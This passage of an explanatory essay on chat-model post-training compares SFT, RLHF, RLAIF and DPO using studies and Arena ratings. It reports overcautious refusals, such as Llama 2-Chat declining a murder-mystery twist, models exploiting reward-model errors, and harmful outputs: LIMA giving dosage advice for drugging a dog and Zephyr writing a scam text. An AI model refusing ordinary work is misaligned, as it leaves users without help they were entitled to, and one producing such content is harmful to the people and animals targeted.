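Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to keep a neighbour's dog quiet at night by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and listed the tablet sizes. The training data contained only 13 full or partial refusals.

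### Three examples in a prompt

Seven months later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the format hypothesis without training a model. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the untuned Llama 2 the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

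The untuned model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals. In an answer about dogs, the untuned model would also have picked the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length. Vicuna, which was tuned only with SFT, differed from the same base model on a similar share of tokens, and on many of the same words.

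These percentages understate the effect of tuning, because one token can determine the rest of the response. If Llama 2-Chat opens with "I cannot", the untuned model will readily continue the refusal, and most of the later tokens will count as unchanged.

Lin and colleagues next wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt for untuned models. It contains 1,011 tokens of general instructions and three sample questions with answers. The sample answers begin with a greeting, use a list where that suits the question, and end on a friendly note. GPT-4 graded the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT graded safety on a separate set of prompts. The table gives the averages of all six scores.

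| Base model | Untuned, plain prompt | Untuned, URIAL | SFT only | SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (Vicuna) | 4.47 (Llama 2-Chat) |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 (Mistral Instruct) | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | not tested | 4.67 (Llama 2-Chat) |

People compared the 70-billion-parameter versions of URIAL and Llama 2-Chat on 100 prompts. They rated 75.1% of the response pairs equal, preferred URIAL in 16.5%, and preferred Llama 2-Chat in 8.4%.

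On ordinary chat prompts, fewer than 700 words of instructions and examples can replace most of the tuning. But the prompt drew on the results of other companies' preference training, since Lin and colleagues modelled the sample answers on ChatGPT's style and adapted the instructions from Llama 2-Chat's system prompt. They also found the open models weak at mathematics and coding, with or without URIAL, and accept that such tasks may still need tuning.

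### Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat on Arena

Arena has a larger comparison of models built on the same base. LMSYS, the group that opened Arena, also built Vicuna. According to LMSYS's model card, *vicuna 7b v1.5*, Vicuna v1.5 is Llama 2 after SFT on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat started from the same pretrained model but went through Meta's five rounds of preference training.

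The table combines Arena's ratings of 18 November 2026 with older figures from *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023), a copy of the site's table. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena rating, November 2023 | Arena rating, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 6.57 | 1,037 | 1,142 ± 7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 6.65 | 1,026 | 1,142 ± 7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.17 | 1,000 | 1,115 ± 9 |
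| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.27 | 1,008 | 1,108 ± 7 |

The two larger models are tied in 2026, after more than 19,000 votes for each. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 10 points. Vicuna 7B leads its counterpart by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 11, and should win 51% of the votes between them. By comparison, InstructGPT's lead over its own SFT version was equivalent to about 176 points.

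Style control can't explain the tie, because both pairs were also within 11 points of each other in the 2023 ratings, which predate style control. It may lower Llama 2-Chat's rating somewhat, since Llama 2-Chat writes longer answers than Vicuna. In Lin and colleagues' test of the 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2-Chat averaged 247 words and Vicuna 185.

Arena's listing of 22 November 2026 ranks the models in the same order, with Vicuna 13B 393rd, Llama 2 13B Chat 394th, Vicuna 7B 407th and Llama 2 7B Chat 411th. The ranked Vicuna models are version 1.5. Arena lists them under the Llama 2 licence, while earlier versions were based on the first Llama and had a non-commercial licence. The 2023 table also links to the 1.5 weights.

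The name is older than that version, however. A Vicuna-13B built on the original Llama ranked first among nine models in the first Arena table, which Chiang and colleagues published in May 2023. Arena has a single entry for Vicuna 13B, so its rating may still include votes for older versions. When Chiang and colleagues separated the versions of GPT-4, they reported that Arena had pooled votes for them until December 2023. If Arena did the same for Vicuna, the older and probably weaker versions may have lowered its rating.

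The larger Vicuna 33B, built on the first Llama, did even better for its size. Its rating in November 2026 was 1,173 ± 6, about the same as Llama 2 70B Chat's 1,171 ± 5. Yet in Meta's human evaluation, a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won more than 75% of comparisons with Vicuna 33B, which would correspond to a lead of at least 190 points on Arena. Meta chose the prompts for its evaluation, whereas Arena's visitors write their own, so a large win in a developer's own evaluation is weak evidence of a high public rating.

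### What refusals may have cost Llama 2-Chat

Preference training may have improved Llama 2-Chat's ordinary answers but also led to refusals that cancelled out the improvement. Lin and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model for a good twist in a murder mystery. It declined because murder mysteries might cause distress, and suggested a scavenger hunt instead.

Arena voters dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons and to separate ethical refusals from those due to missing abilities or information. Voters penalized the ethical refusals significantly. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were even less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinated answers. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals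 from 1.23 to 1.91, but refusals still scored lowest.

Lin and colleagues' grades for the 7-billion-parameter models show the same trade-off. Llama 2-Chat scored higher than Vicuna for safety (5.00 to 4.60) but lower for helpfulness (4.10 to 4.43). These differences nearly cancel, so the two averages in the earlier table are almost equal.

By a rough calculation, refusals could have hidden a moderate gain for Llama 2-Chat over Vicuna on Arena, but hardly one as large as InstructGPT's. Suppose Llama 2-Chat lost every vote in which it refused. If it refused 10% of prompts and still won half of all votes against Vicuna, it must have won 56% of the rest, a lead of about 39 points. For its win rate on the rest to match InstructGPT's 73.4%, it would have had to refuse about 32% of prompts. In Meta's tests it refused at most 27% of deliberately borderline prompts, so its rate on everyday prompts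 was probably much lower.

### Preferences at second hand

Vicuna's training data, which were ChatGPT conversations posted on ShareGPT, are a more serious problem for the claim that SFT is enough. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so the conversations contained the kind of answer that people had preferred. If RLHF taught ChatGPT to name the president, give the dates and stop, Vicuna can learn to do the same, although nobody compared pairs of its own answers to train it. ShareGPT users may also have selected for better answers by posting the conversations they liked.

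The Arena ratings therefore compare Meta's preference training with an imitation of OpenAI's. A developer could match Llama 2-Chat's rating without buying 1.4 million preference comparisons, but only because another company had already paid for its own. We still don't know what rating Llama 2 would have reached without any preference data, whether used directly or through imitation of another model.

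Imitation also has limits that voters may miss. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that it improved the style, persona and instruction-following of open models but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving, and that crowd workers had trouble seeing the difference. The paper concludes that a developer with an equally good base model can easily copy a rival's behaviour without expensive annotation. This is consistent with the near-equal ratings of Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat.

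SFT can also introduce mistakes. In a test by Lin and colleagues, Mistral Instruct answered that Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the untuned Mistral with the URIAL prompt correctly answered "Meta Platforms Inc."

LIMA is a clearer example than Vicuna of training without preferences, since people wrote its training answers, but preferences also influenced which answers were chosen. The team took the top-voted answer to each Stack Exchange question, requiring a score of at least 10, and picked Reddit pieces from among the most upvoted. The largest public preference dataset that Meta listed also comes from Stack Exchange votes, though LIMA used only the preferred answers and discarded the rest. Later researchers tested the teacher's role more directly by replacing the model that wrote the SFT examples with a stronger one and measuring what AI feedback still added.

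### The format hypothesis since 2025

Recent work supports a weaker form of the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that transferring only the superficial part of tuning, roughly the choice of wording, to an untuned model was enough to make it safe and non-toxic. The model still scored below the fully tuned one on GSM (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods), so at least some of what tuning adds is more than style.

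*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) provides more favourable evidence and makes the hypothesis measurable. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and restates the hypothesis as the claim that access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter. The program can include a prompt, a small set of training examples or a compact change to the weights. URIAL's prompt, for example, is about four kilobytes of text.

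In experiments on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well. In many cases, though, strong performance required programs of megabytes or gigabytes before post-training and less than a kilobyte after it. These results suggest that post-training makes abilities acquired in pretraining far easier to reach.

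Even if tuning changed only the format of a model's answers, the preference stage could still raise its leaderboard rank, because voters favor well-formatted answers. When Li and colleagues first controlled for style in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

The length of a program also doesn't show how much work it took to find. Lin and colleagues could describe a popular style in three sample answers because OpenAI had already paid people to compare answers and had trained ChatGPT on their choices.

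## Google's comparison of human and AI feedback

Vicuna's developers benefited from human comparisons indirectly, by training it on answers from a model that had learned from such comparisons. Another way to avoid the expense of collecting human comparisons is to have a language model make them. Anthropic did this for part of its data in December 2022. In 2023, researchers at Google tested whether a model's comparisons work as well as people's when everything else stays the same.

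### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had earlier trained an assistant on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that applied 16 written principles, called a constitution.

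The first phase is a form of SFT. Anthropic starts with a model it has already trained with RLHF to be helpful, and gives it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then have the model criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the example, the rewritten answer advises against the hacking. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

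In the second phase, RLAIF, the model from the first phase writes two answers to each harmful prompt. An AI judge receives both answers as a multiple-choice question, along with one of the principles, and the probabilities it assigns to (A) and (B) become the label. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train one reward model. People still supplied about 43% of the labels, as well as the feedback used to train the helpful model in the first phase.

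Crowdworkers found the model trained with AI labels for harmlessness more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the test favoured the AI labels. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one, an instruction that the people who produced the older human labels had not been given.

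### How Google's AI judge labelled a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner comparison. They took pairs of answers that humans had already labelled by preference and had an AI judge label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same SFT model. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained the Extra-Small version of Google's PaLM 2 and used the Large version, which had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning, as the judge.

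The judge's prompt introduced the task, gave the text and the two answers, and ended with words such as "Preferred Summary=". For summaries, the best prompt also defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The judge first explained which summary was better. The researchers then added this explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token.

The order of the two summaries affected the judge's choice. When the researchers swapped them, the Large judge still picked the same position in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The Extra-Small judge did so in 56%, nearly always the second. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every pair through the judge in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

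Suppose the judge gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The reward model's loss on this pair is lowest when A scores 0.41 above B, because σ(0.41) is 0.6.

With the best prompts, the judge agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful pairs and 72% of harmless pairs. People agree with one another on 73% to 77% of the summary data. The judge's 78% is slightly inflated, though, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the annotator was confident.

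Small differences in labelling affected the trained model. A more detailed prompt with a written explanation raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting model to the one from the simpler prompt 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on the better labels predicted human choices less accurately, at 74.2% against 77.9%. A reward model's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how good a chat model it will produce.

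### What human raters preferred

Human raters ranked the finished models' answers. Because raters tend to like longer answers, Lee and colleagues also estimated what each win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
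| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Both kinds of feedback clearly improved on SFT, and the raw win rates show no statistically significant difference between them. Length explains much of the gain on summaries. On Arena's scale, RLAIF's lead over SFT would be about 156 points before adjusting for length and 63 after. On the Stanford Human Preferences data, neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully beat SFT after correcting for length.

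Finding no difference between two methods does not show that they are equal. The raters saw about 2,000 sets of answers across all the experiments. If one comparison used 500 of them, the sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way, enough to hide a small advantage for human labels.

For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately, since many were equally safe. They rated 64% of the SFT model's answers harmless, 76% of the RLHF model's and 88% of the RLAIF model's. RLAIF's lead over RLHF is significant. One possible reason for it is that the human labels for this task were noisy. A reward model trained on them predicted only 72% of the held-out human choices, compared with 79% for summaries.

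The experiment supports replacing human labels with AI labels on three narrow tasks, but it can't be used to estimate how much an open model's leaderboard rating would rise. The PaLM 2 models were closed, and the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, whereas Arena's visitors ask about anything. In late 2023, developers of small open models, including Zephyr-7B and Starling-7B, began to test whether AI feedback would improve their models' ratings.

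### Judges no larger than the model in training

The improvement might have come from using a judge stronger than the model being trained. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with the Extra-Small model as the judge. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, but raters still preferred the trained model to the SFT model 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length. The 68% was not significantly lower than the 71% achieved with the Large judge.

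They also tried a version without a reward model, called direct RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the Extra-Small judge grades each new answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it assigns 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1, which the researchers rescale to between −1 and 1. Because the judge grades every new answer directly, there is no reward model to go out of date, which is a problem Meta had handled by buying fresh comparisons. But the judge has to run throughout training.

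Direct RLAIF beat SFT 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. It also won 60% of comparisons against the version that used a reward model and the same small judge. In the dialogue test, the judge and the starting model had the same weights, so the improvement can't have come from a stronger teacher. This result fits the argument that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

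Lambert had a different experience, writing in Interconnects in early 2025 that AI feedback became possible for RLHF only with GPT-4-class models. The two accounts can both be true, since grading a short summary is much easier than grading answers to every kind of chat prompt.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Human labels did better in another experiment. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a cheap simulation of human feedback for testing training methods. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with SFT on 10,000 examples, then collected both human and simulated labels for pairs of its answers.

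The simulated annotators were 13 combinations of prompts and commercial language models. As a group, they agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, while a fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. For training, the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency. The table gives win rates against OpenAI's DaVinci003 on 805 instructions.

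| Model | Source of preference labels | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 44% | 37% |
| PPO | People | 55% | Not reported |
| PPO | One GPT-4 prompt | 50% | Not reported |
| PPO | Simulated annotators with added noise | 43% | 47% |

PPO on human labels added 11 points to the SFT model's win rate, and PPO on GPT-4's labels added 6. The 5-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. But the same small pool of crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the results, which may have favoured the model trained on their labels. Google's raters had not labelled the training pairs, which could be one reason human and AI feedback performed about equally in its experiment.

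The last row shows why benchmarks with an AI judge should be read with caution. Training on simulated labels raised the win rate by 10 points according to the simulated judges, but people saw no improvement.

SFT accounted for most of the progress. The pretrained LLaMA won only 7% of comparisons in the human test. SFT added 37 points, and PPO then added 11. PPO also more than doubled the length of the answers, and both human and simulated judges liked longer answers. Crowdworkers rated the small PPO model slightly above ChatGPT, at 55% to 53%, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. ChatGPT had no such limit on AlpacaEval, where it won 89% of comparisons with DaVinci003 and the PPO model won 44%.

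### The price of an AI label

| Estimate | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.06 | $0.67 |
| Dubois and colleagues, for training | $0.006 | $0.30 |
| Interconnects, early 2025 | Under $0.01 | $5 to $20 |

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of AI labels from GPT-4's September 2023 prices, although their judge was PaLM 2. Each label took two passes, one for each order of the responses, and each pass used 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of explanation. They based the human price on Google Cloud's rate for reading about 300 words, which leaves out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. Dubois and colleagues' human price is what they paid crowdworkers for short, single-turn comparisons. The Interconnects figure is much higher, partly because it reflects what AI companies pay professional vendors.

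Lambert estimates that the human labels Meta bought for Llama 2-Chat cost $8 million. AI labels for the same number of pairs would cost about $14,000 at a cent each, so a small team can afford to relabel its data whenever its model or instructions change.

### Noise and bias

In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. Dubois and colleagues measured the noise and found that a single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while a label from one GPT-4 prompt differed from the majority of that prompt's repeated labels only 10% of the time.

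More labels reduce noise. If three people each pick the better answer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. More labels from a single AI judge don't reduce its bias.

A consistent bias is also hard to notice. With human labels, Dubois and colleagues found that win rates rose as they optimised harder against the reward model, then fell as the model being trained began to exploit the reward model's errors. When one GPT-4 prompt both labelled the pairs and judged the results, win rates did not fall. A developer who relied on that judge would train for too long without noticing.

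Developers can make an AI judge less uniform. Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random for each label, which made the reward model more robust than using a single principle did. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it gave every answer a probability near 0% or 100%, and training on those labels led to more extreme responses. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Even so, models they trained for too long added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

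The rule of thumb understates the bias in human data. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, and averaging across annotators doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

### Mixing the two

Lee and colleagues' first attempt to combine human and AI feedback did not improve on human feedback alone, though a combination might do better than either if people and AI judges make different mistakes. A reward model trained on both sets of summary labels produced a model that beat SFT 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

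More recent work has people check only the pairs where their judgement is most useful. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label every pair, trained a reward model on the labels, and then sorted the pairs by how well the reward model's scores fitted them. If the scores strongly support a label, the pair is probably easy and the label correct. A label that the scores strongly contradict is probably wrong, so the method reverses it automatically. People check the most doubtful of the remaining pairs, and the cycle starts again with a new reward model. On Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

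Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a much smaller judge. They trained a model of 125 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in Anthropic's data and had it label the rest. In the DPO loss, each pair then counted according to the small model's confidence:

`weight = 2 · ( σ(d) − 0.5 )`

Here d is the difference between the small model's scores for the two answers. A pair with equal scores has no weight, a difference of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. A larger model trained this way outperformed one trained on all the human labels, perhaps because the weighting reduced the influence of mistakes and pairs with similar scores. But this result comes from a single training run scored by another reward model, and AlpacaFarm's simulated gains are a reason to want human ratings as well.

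In the same lecture, Lambert notes that no study has yet determined the best balance of human and AI feedback across all domains. Academic researchers can rarely get enough good human data to try. The leading companies still collect it and treat it as a competitive advantage, though Lambert suspects some of the advantage comes from their users' prompts and implicit feedback.

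## Zephyr-7B and Starling-7B, small open models trained on AI feedback

Google had tested AI feedback on closed models, and by late 2023 a small team could try it on an open one. The French company Mistral AI had released Mistral 7B, a pretrained model that matched much larger ones on many benchmarks, and anyone could pay to use GPT-4 as a judge. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released the chat model Zephyr-7B in October, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Starling-7B in November.

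### Zephyr's training data

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe with no human annotators. For SFT, the team started with UltraChat, 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A first model trained on all of them capitalised words wrongly and opened answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when the user asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 conversations.

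The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, from models such as Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria that included honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest average score as the winner and picked the loser at random from the other three. Always picking the lowest-scoring answer would have given DPO easier and less varied pairs.

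Zephyr's own SFT model wrote none of these answers, so the labels didn't cover its mistakes. But using a ready-made dataset made training very cheap. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 NVIDIA A100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $64 to $128, not counting GPT-4's labels or failed runs.

### What DPO added to Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in several ways to separate the effects of SFT and DPO. AlpacaEval here refers to the original version, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from OpenAI's older DaVinci003.

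| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (final model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

One pass of DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 0.4 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2, though the paper describes the pass as a large improvement on both benchmarks. Three passes raised the win rate from 85.7% to 90.6%, a gain of about three times the standard error of the difference. Against the same opponent, that gain equals about 83 points on Arena's scale, roughly half of InstructGPT's lead over its SFT version. But people judged InstructGPT, whereas GPT-4 both scored Zephyr's training data and judged the result. Tunstall and colleagues list the use of GPT-4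 as a judge as their main limitation, since it tends to favour models that learned from it and long answers that may be wrong.

DPO failed without SFT partly because the model never learned the chat format. In one example, it correctly answered a riddle about overtaking the second person in a race, but then kept printing the markers that open a new turn.

More SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers lowered both scores, so the gain from DPO did not come simply from training on good answers. However, those answers came from whichever of four models scored highest on each prompt. The experiment did not test answers from GPT-4 alone, which might have worked better.

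Tunstall and colleagues were surprised that overfitting did no harm. After one pass of DPO training, the model ranked every training pair correctly, which usually means a model is memorising its data, yet two more passes still improved the benchmark scores. But when they ran SFT for more than one pass first, longer DPO training made the model worse.

In one example, a startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, and the DPO model correctly gave $12,000. The team says it cherry-picked this example. Zephyr remained much worse than commercial models at mathematics and coding, and it had no safety training. When the team asked for a scam text message, the DPO model wrote one requesting bank details and added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

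### Starling's rankings and reward model

The Berkeley team built its own preference dataset, Nectar, by having GPT-4 rank several answers to each prompt. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Nectar contains 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million comparisons. That is about 21 comparisons per prompt, the number of pairs in a ranking of seven answers. Meta bought only 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, but the pairs in Nectar overlap more. If GPT-4 ranks answer A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds little information.

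In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained a reward model on Nectar and then used it for reinforcement learning with advantage-induced policy alignment, an alternative to PPO. Starling therefore learned from scores for its own new answers, whereas Zephyr learned only from other models' answers.

Starling also started from a finished chat model, OpenChat 3.5, which another team had built on Mistral 7B. OpenChat's developers had trained it on conversations of mixed quality, each labeled by source, so that it learned to distinguish GPT-4's answers from weaker ones. Users request answers like GPT-4's with a prompt format that begins "GPT4 Correct User". Comparing Starling with OpenChat therefore measures what AI feedback added to a model that had already learned to imitate GPT-4.

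Starling scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, up from OpenChat's 7.81, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 92.0%, up from 88.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 63.9, slightly below OpenChat's 64.3. Zhu and colleagues advertised that Starling beat every model on MT-Bench except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but its lead over Claude 2 was 0.03 points. Each MT-Bench score is an average of only 160 grades, and if those grades have a standard deviation of 2.5, the margin of error on each score is about 0.4.

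### What Arena voters thought

Both models did much worse with Arena's visitors than with GPT-4 as the judge. The table lists the developers' benchmark scores, the ratings that Chiang and colleagues published in December 2023, and the ratings on Arena on 18 November 2026. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena, December 2023 | Arena, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
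| Starling Alpha (7B) | 8.09 | 92.0% | 1,083 | 1,168 ± 8 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (7B) | 7.81 | 88.5% | 1,077 | 1,183 ± 10 |
| Zephyr Beta (7B) | 7.34 | 90.6% | 1,045 | 1,131 ± 9 |
| Vicuna 33B | 7.12 | 89.0% | 1,093 | 1,173 ± 6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 6.86 | 92.7% | 1,069 | 1,171 ± 5 |

Zephyr's lead over Llama 2 70B Chat on MT-Bench was one of the paper's main results. However, Zephyr's Arena rating was 24 points below that model's in 2023 and 40 points below it in 2026. With a 40-point gap, Zephyr should win 44% of the votes between the two. Vicuna 33B, which had no preference stage, scored lower than Zephyr on both automatic benchmarks but had the highest Arena rating of the five models in December 2023.

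Starling also scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench, by 8.09 to 7.94. On Arena, however, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,106 and 1,112 points in December 2023, at least 23 more than Starling. These were still good results for models with 7 billion parameters. Starling was rated higher than a Llama 2-Chat model ten times its size, though this was partly due to its stronger base model, Mistral 7B.

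The AlpacaEval scores were also bunched near the top because DaVinci003 had become an easy opponent. Starling and Llama 2 70B Chat each won 14% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model in AlpacaEval 2, and Zephyr won 11%, all before correcting for response length.

Arena has no rating for Zephyr's SFT version, so its votes can't show how much DPO added. The nearest comparison is the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct, which Tunstall and colleagues list as an SFT model. In November 2026 it had 1,111 ± 9 points, 20 fewer than Zephyr, so Zephyr should win about 53% of votes between them. The two models share a base but had different SFT data, so DPO may account for only part of this small lead.

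### Starling's lead disappears

Starling's effect on its starting model is easier to check. In March 2024, the startup Nexusflow released a second version, Starling Beta, trained with a larger reward model and PPO. It started from OpenChat's January 2024 update, which Arena rates separately.

| Starting model and its Starling version | Arena before style control | Arena, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
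| OpenChat 3.5 | 1,077 (December 2023) | 1,183 ± 10 |
| Starling Alpha | 1,083 | 1,168 ± 8 |
| OpenChat 3.5, January 2024 update | 1,098 (May 2024) | 1,183 ± 8 |
| Starling Beta | 1,118 | 1,171 ± 7 |

Alpha went from 6 points above its starting model to 15 below it, and Beta went from 20 above to 12 below. If the errors are independent, the margins of error on the two 2026 differences are about 13 and 11 points, so both deficits are only slightly larger than chance would explain. But Cherry AI's *Model Rankings*, a copy of Arena's table from February 2026, has the same differences to within a point, so the deficits aren't limited to one edition of the board.

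The reversal is most likely due to style control, which LMSYS (2024) introduced that August. If training on GPT-4's rankings made Starling's answers longer or more heavily formatted, they would have won some votes for that, and style control would remove the advantage. Zhu and colleagues warn that Starling's output is occasionally verbose.

Other changes could have contributed. Alpha had only 2,250 votes in December 2023, compared with more than 10,000 by 2026, so its early 6-point lead may have been noise. Arena also changed how it weights votes in 2025. Isolating the effect of style control would require fitting the same votes with and without the style terms. Still, Beta's 32-point swing is large, and neither version still has a lead that could be credited to better content.

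### Swapping the teacher

Zephyr's and Starling's SFT data also came from different models. Zephyr first imitated GPT-3.5 Turbo and then learned from the judgements of GPT-4, a stronger model. Part of DPO's benefit might therefore have come from GPT-4's involvement, which SFT on GPT-4's own answers could have provided more directly. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the teacher, the model that writes the SFT answers.

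The study used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, whose existing answers came from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude then answered the same prompts. The base models were versions of Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek. In the SFT-only condition, a base model was trained on one teacher's answers to all the prompts.

In the AI feedback condition, the researchers used only 10% of the prompts for SFT, since more SFT data had barely improved Llama 7B. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 or Claude judged an answer from the teacher against one from the SFT model, and the researchers trained on these pairs with DPO. Including a teacher's answer in each pair worked better than using two answers from the SFT model. The same judge then scored the results on AlpacaEval with the same prompt, which should have favoured the models trained on its feedback.

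Here are the results with GPT-4 as the judge:

| SFT answers from | AI feedback | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gains that could exceed 10 points, but much less for Llama 7B |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 answers with GPT-4 feedback, for every base model |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than GPT-4 answers alone |

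Claude's answers and feedback produced the same pattern. Llama 7B did better after SFT on Claude's answers to all the prompts than after SFT on a tenth of them followed by training on Claude's feedback. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback in popular open models were "virtually entirely" due to weak teachers.

This fits the two models' benchmark scores. Zephyr, which had a weak teacher and a strong judge, gained 0.70 on MT-Bench. Starling gained 0.28, and its judge was GPT-4, whose answers OpenChat had already imitated. The two teams used different algorithms and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

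AlpacaEval may have exaggerated the strength of SFT on GPT-4's answers, because GPT-4 was also the evaluator and may have favored text that resembled its own. Arena's human votes provide a rough check. OpenHermes 2.5 is also built on Mistral 7B, and its developer used SFT, mainly on GPT-4's answers, without a preference stage. In November 2026 it had 1,176 ± 10 points, 45 more than Zephyr, which gives it an expected 56% of votes between the two. It was 30 points ahead in December 2023, before style control. The models' training prompts and amount of data also differed, but the votes are consistent with Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that a better teacher can help more than a preference stage.

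### Why imitation can work better

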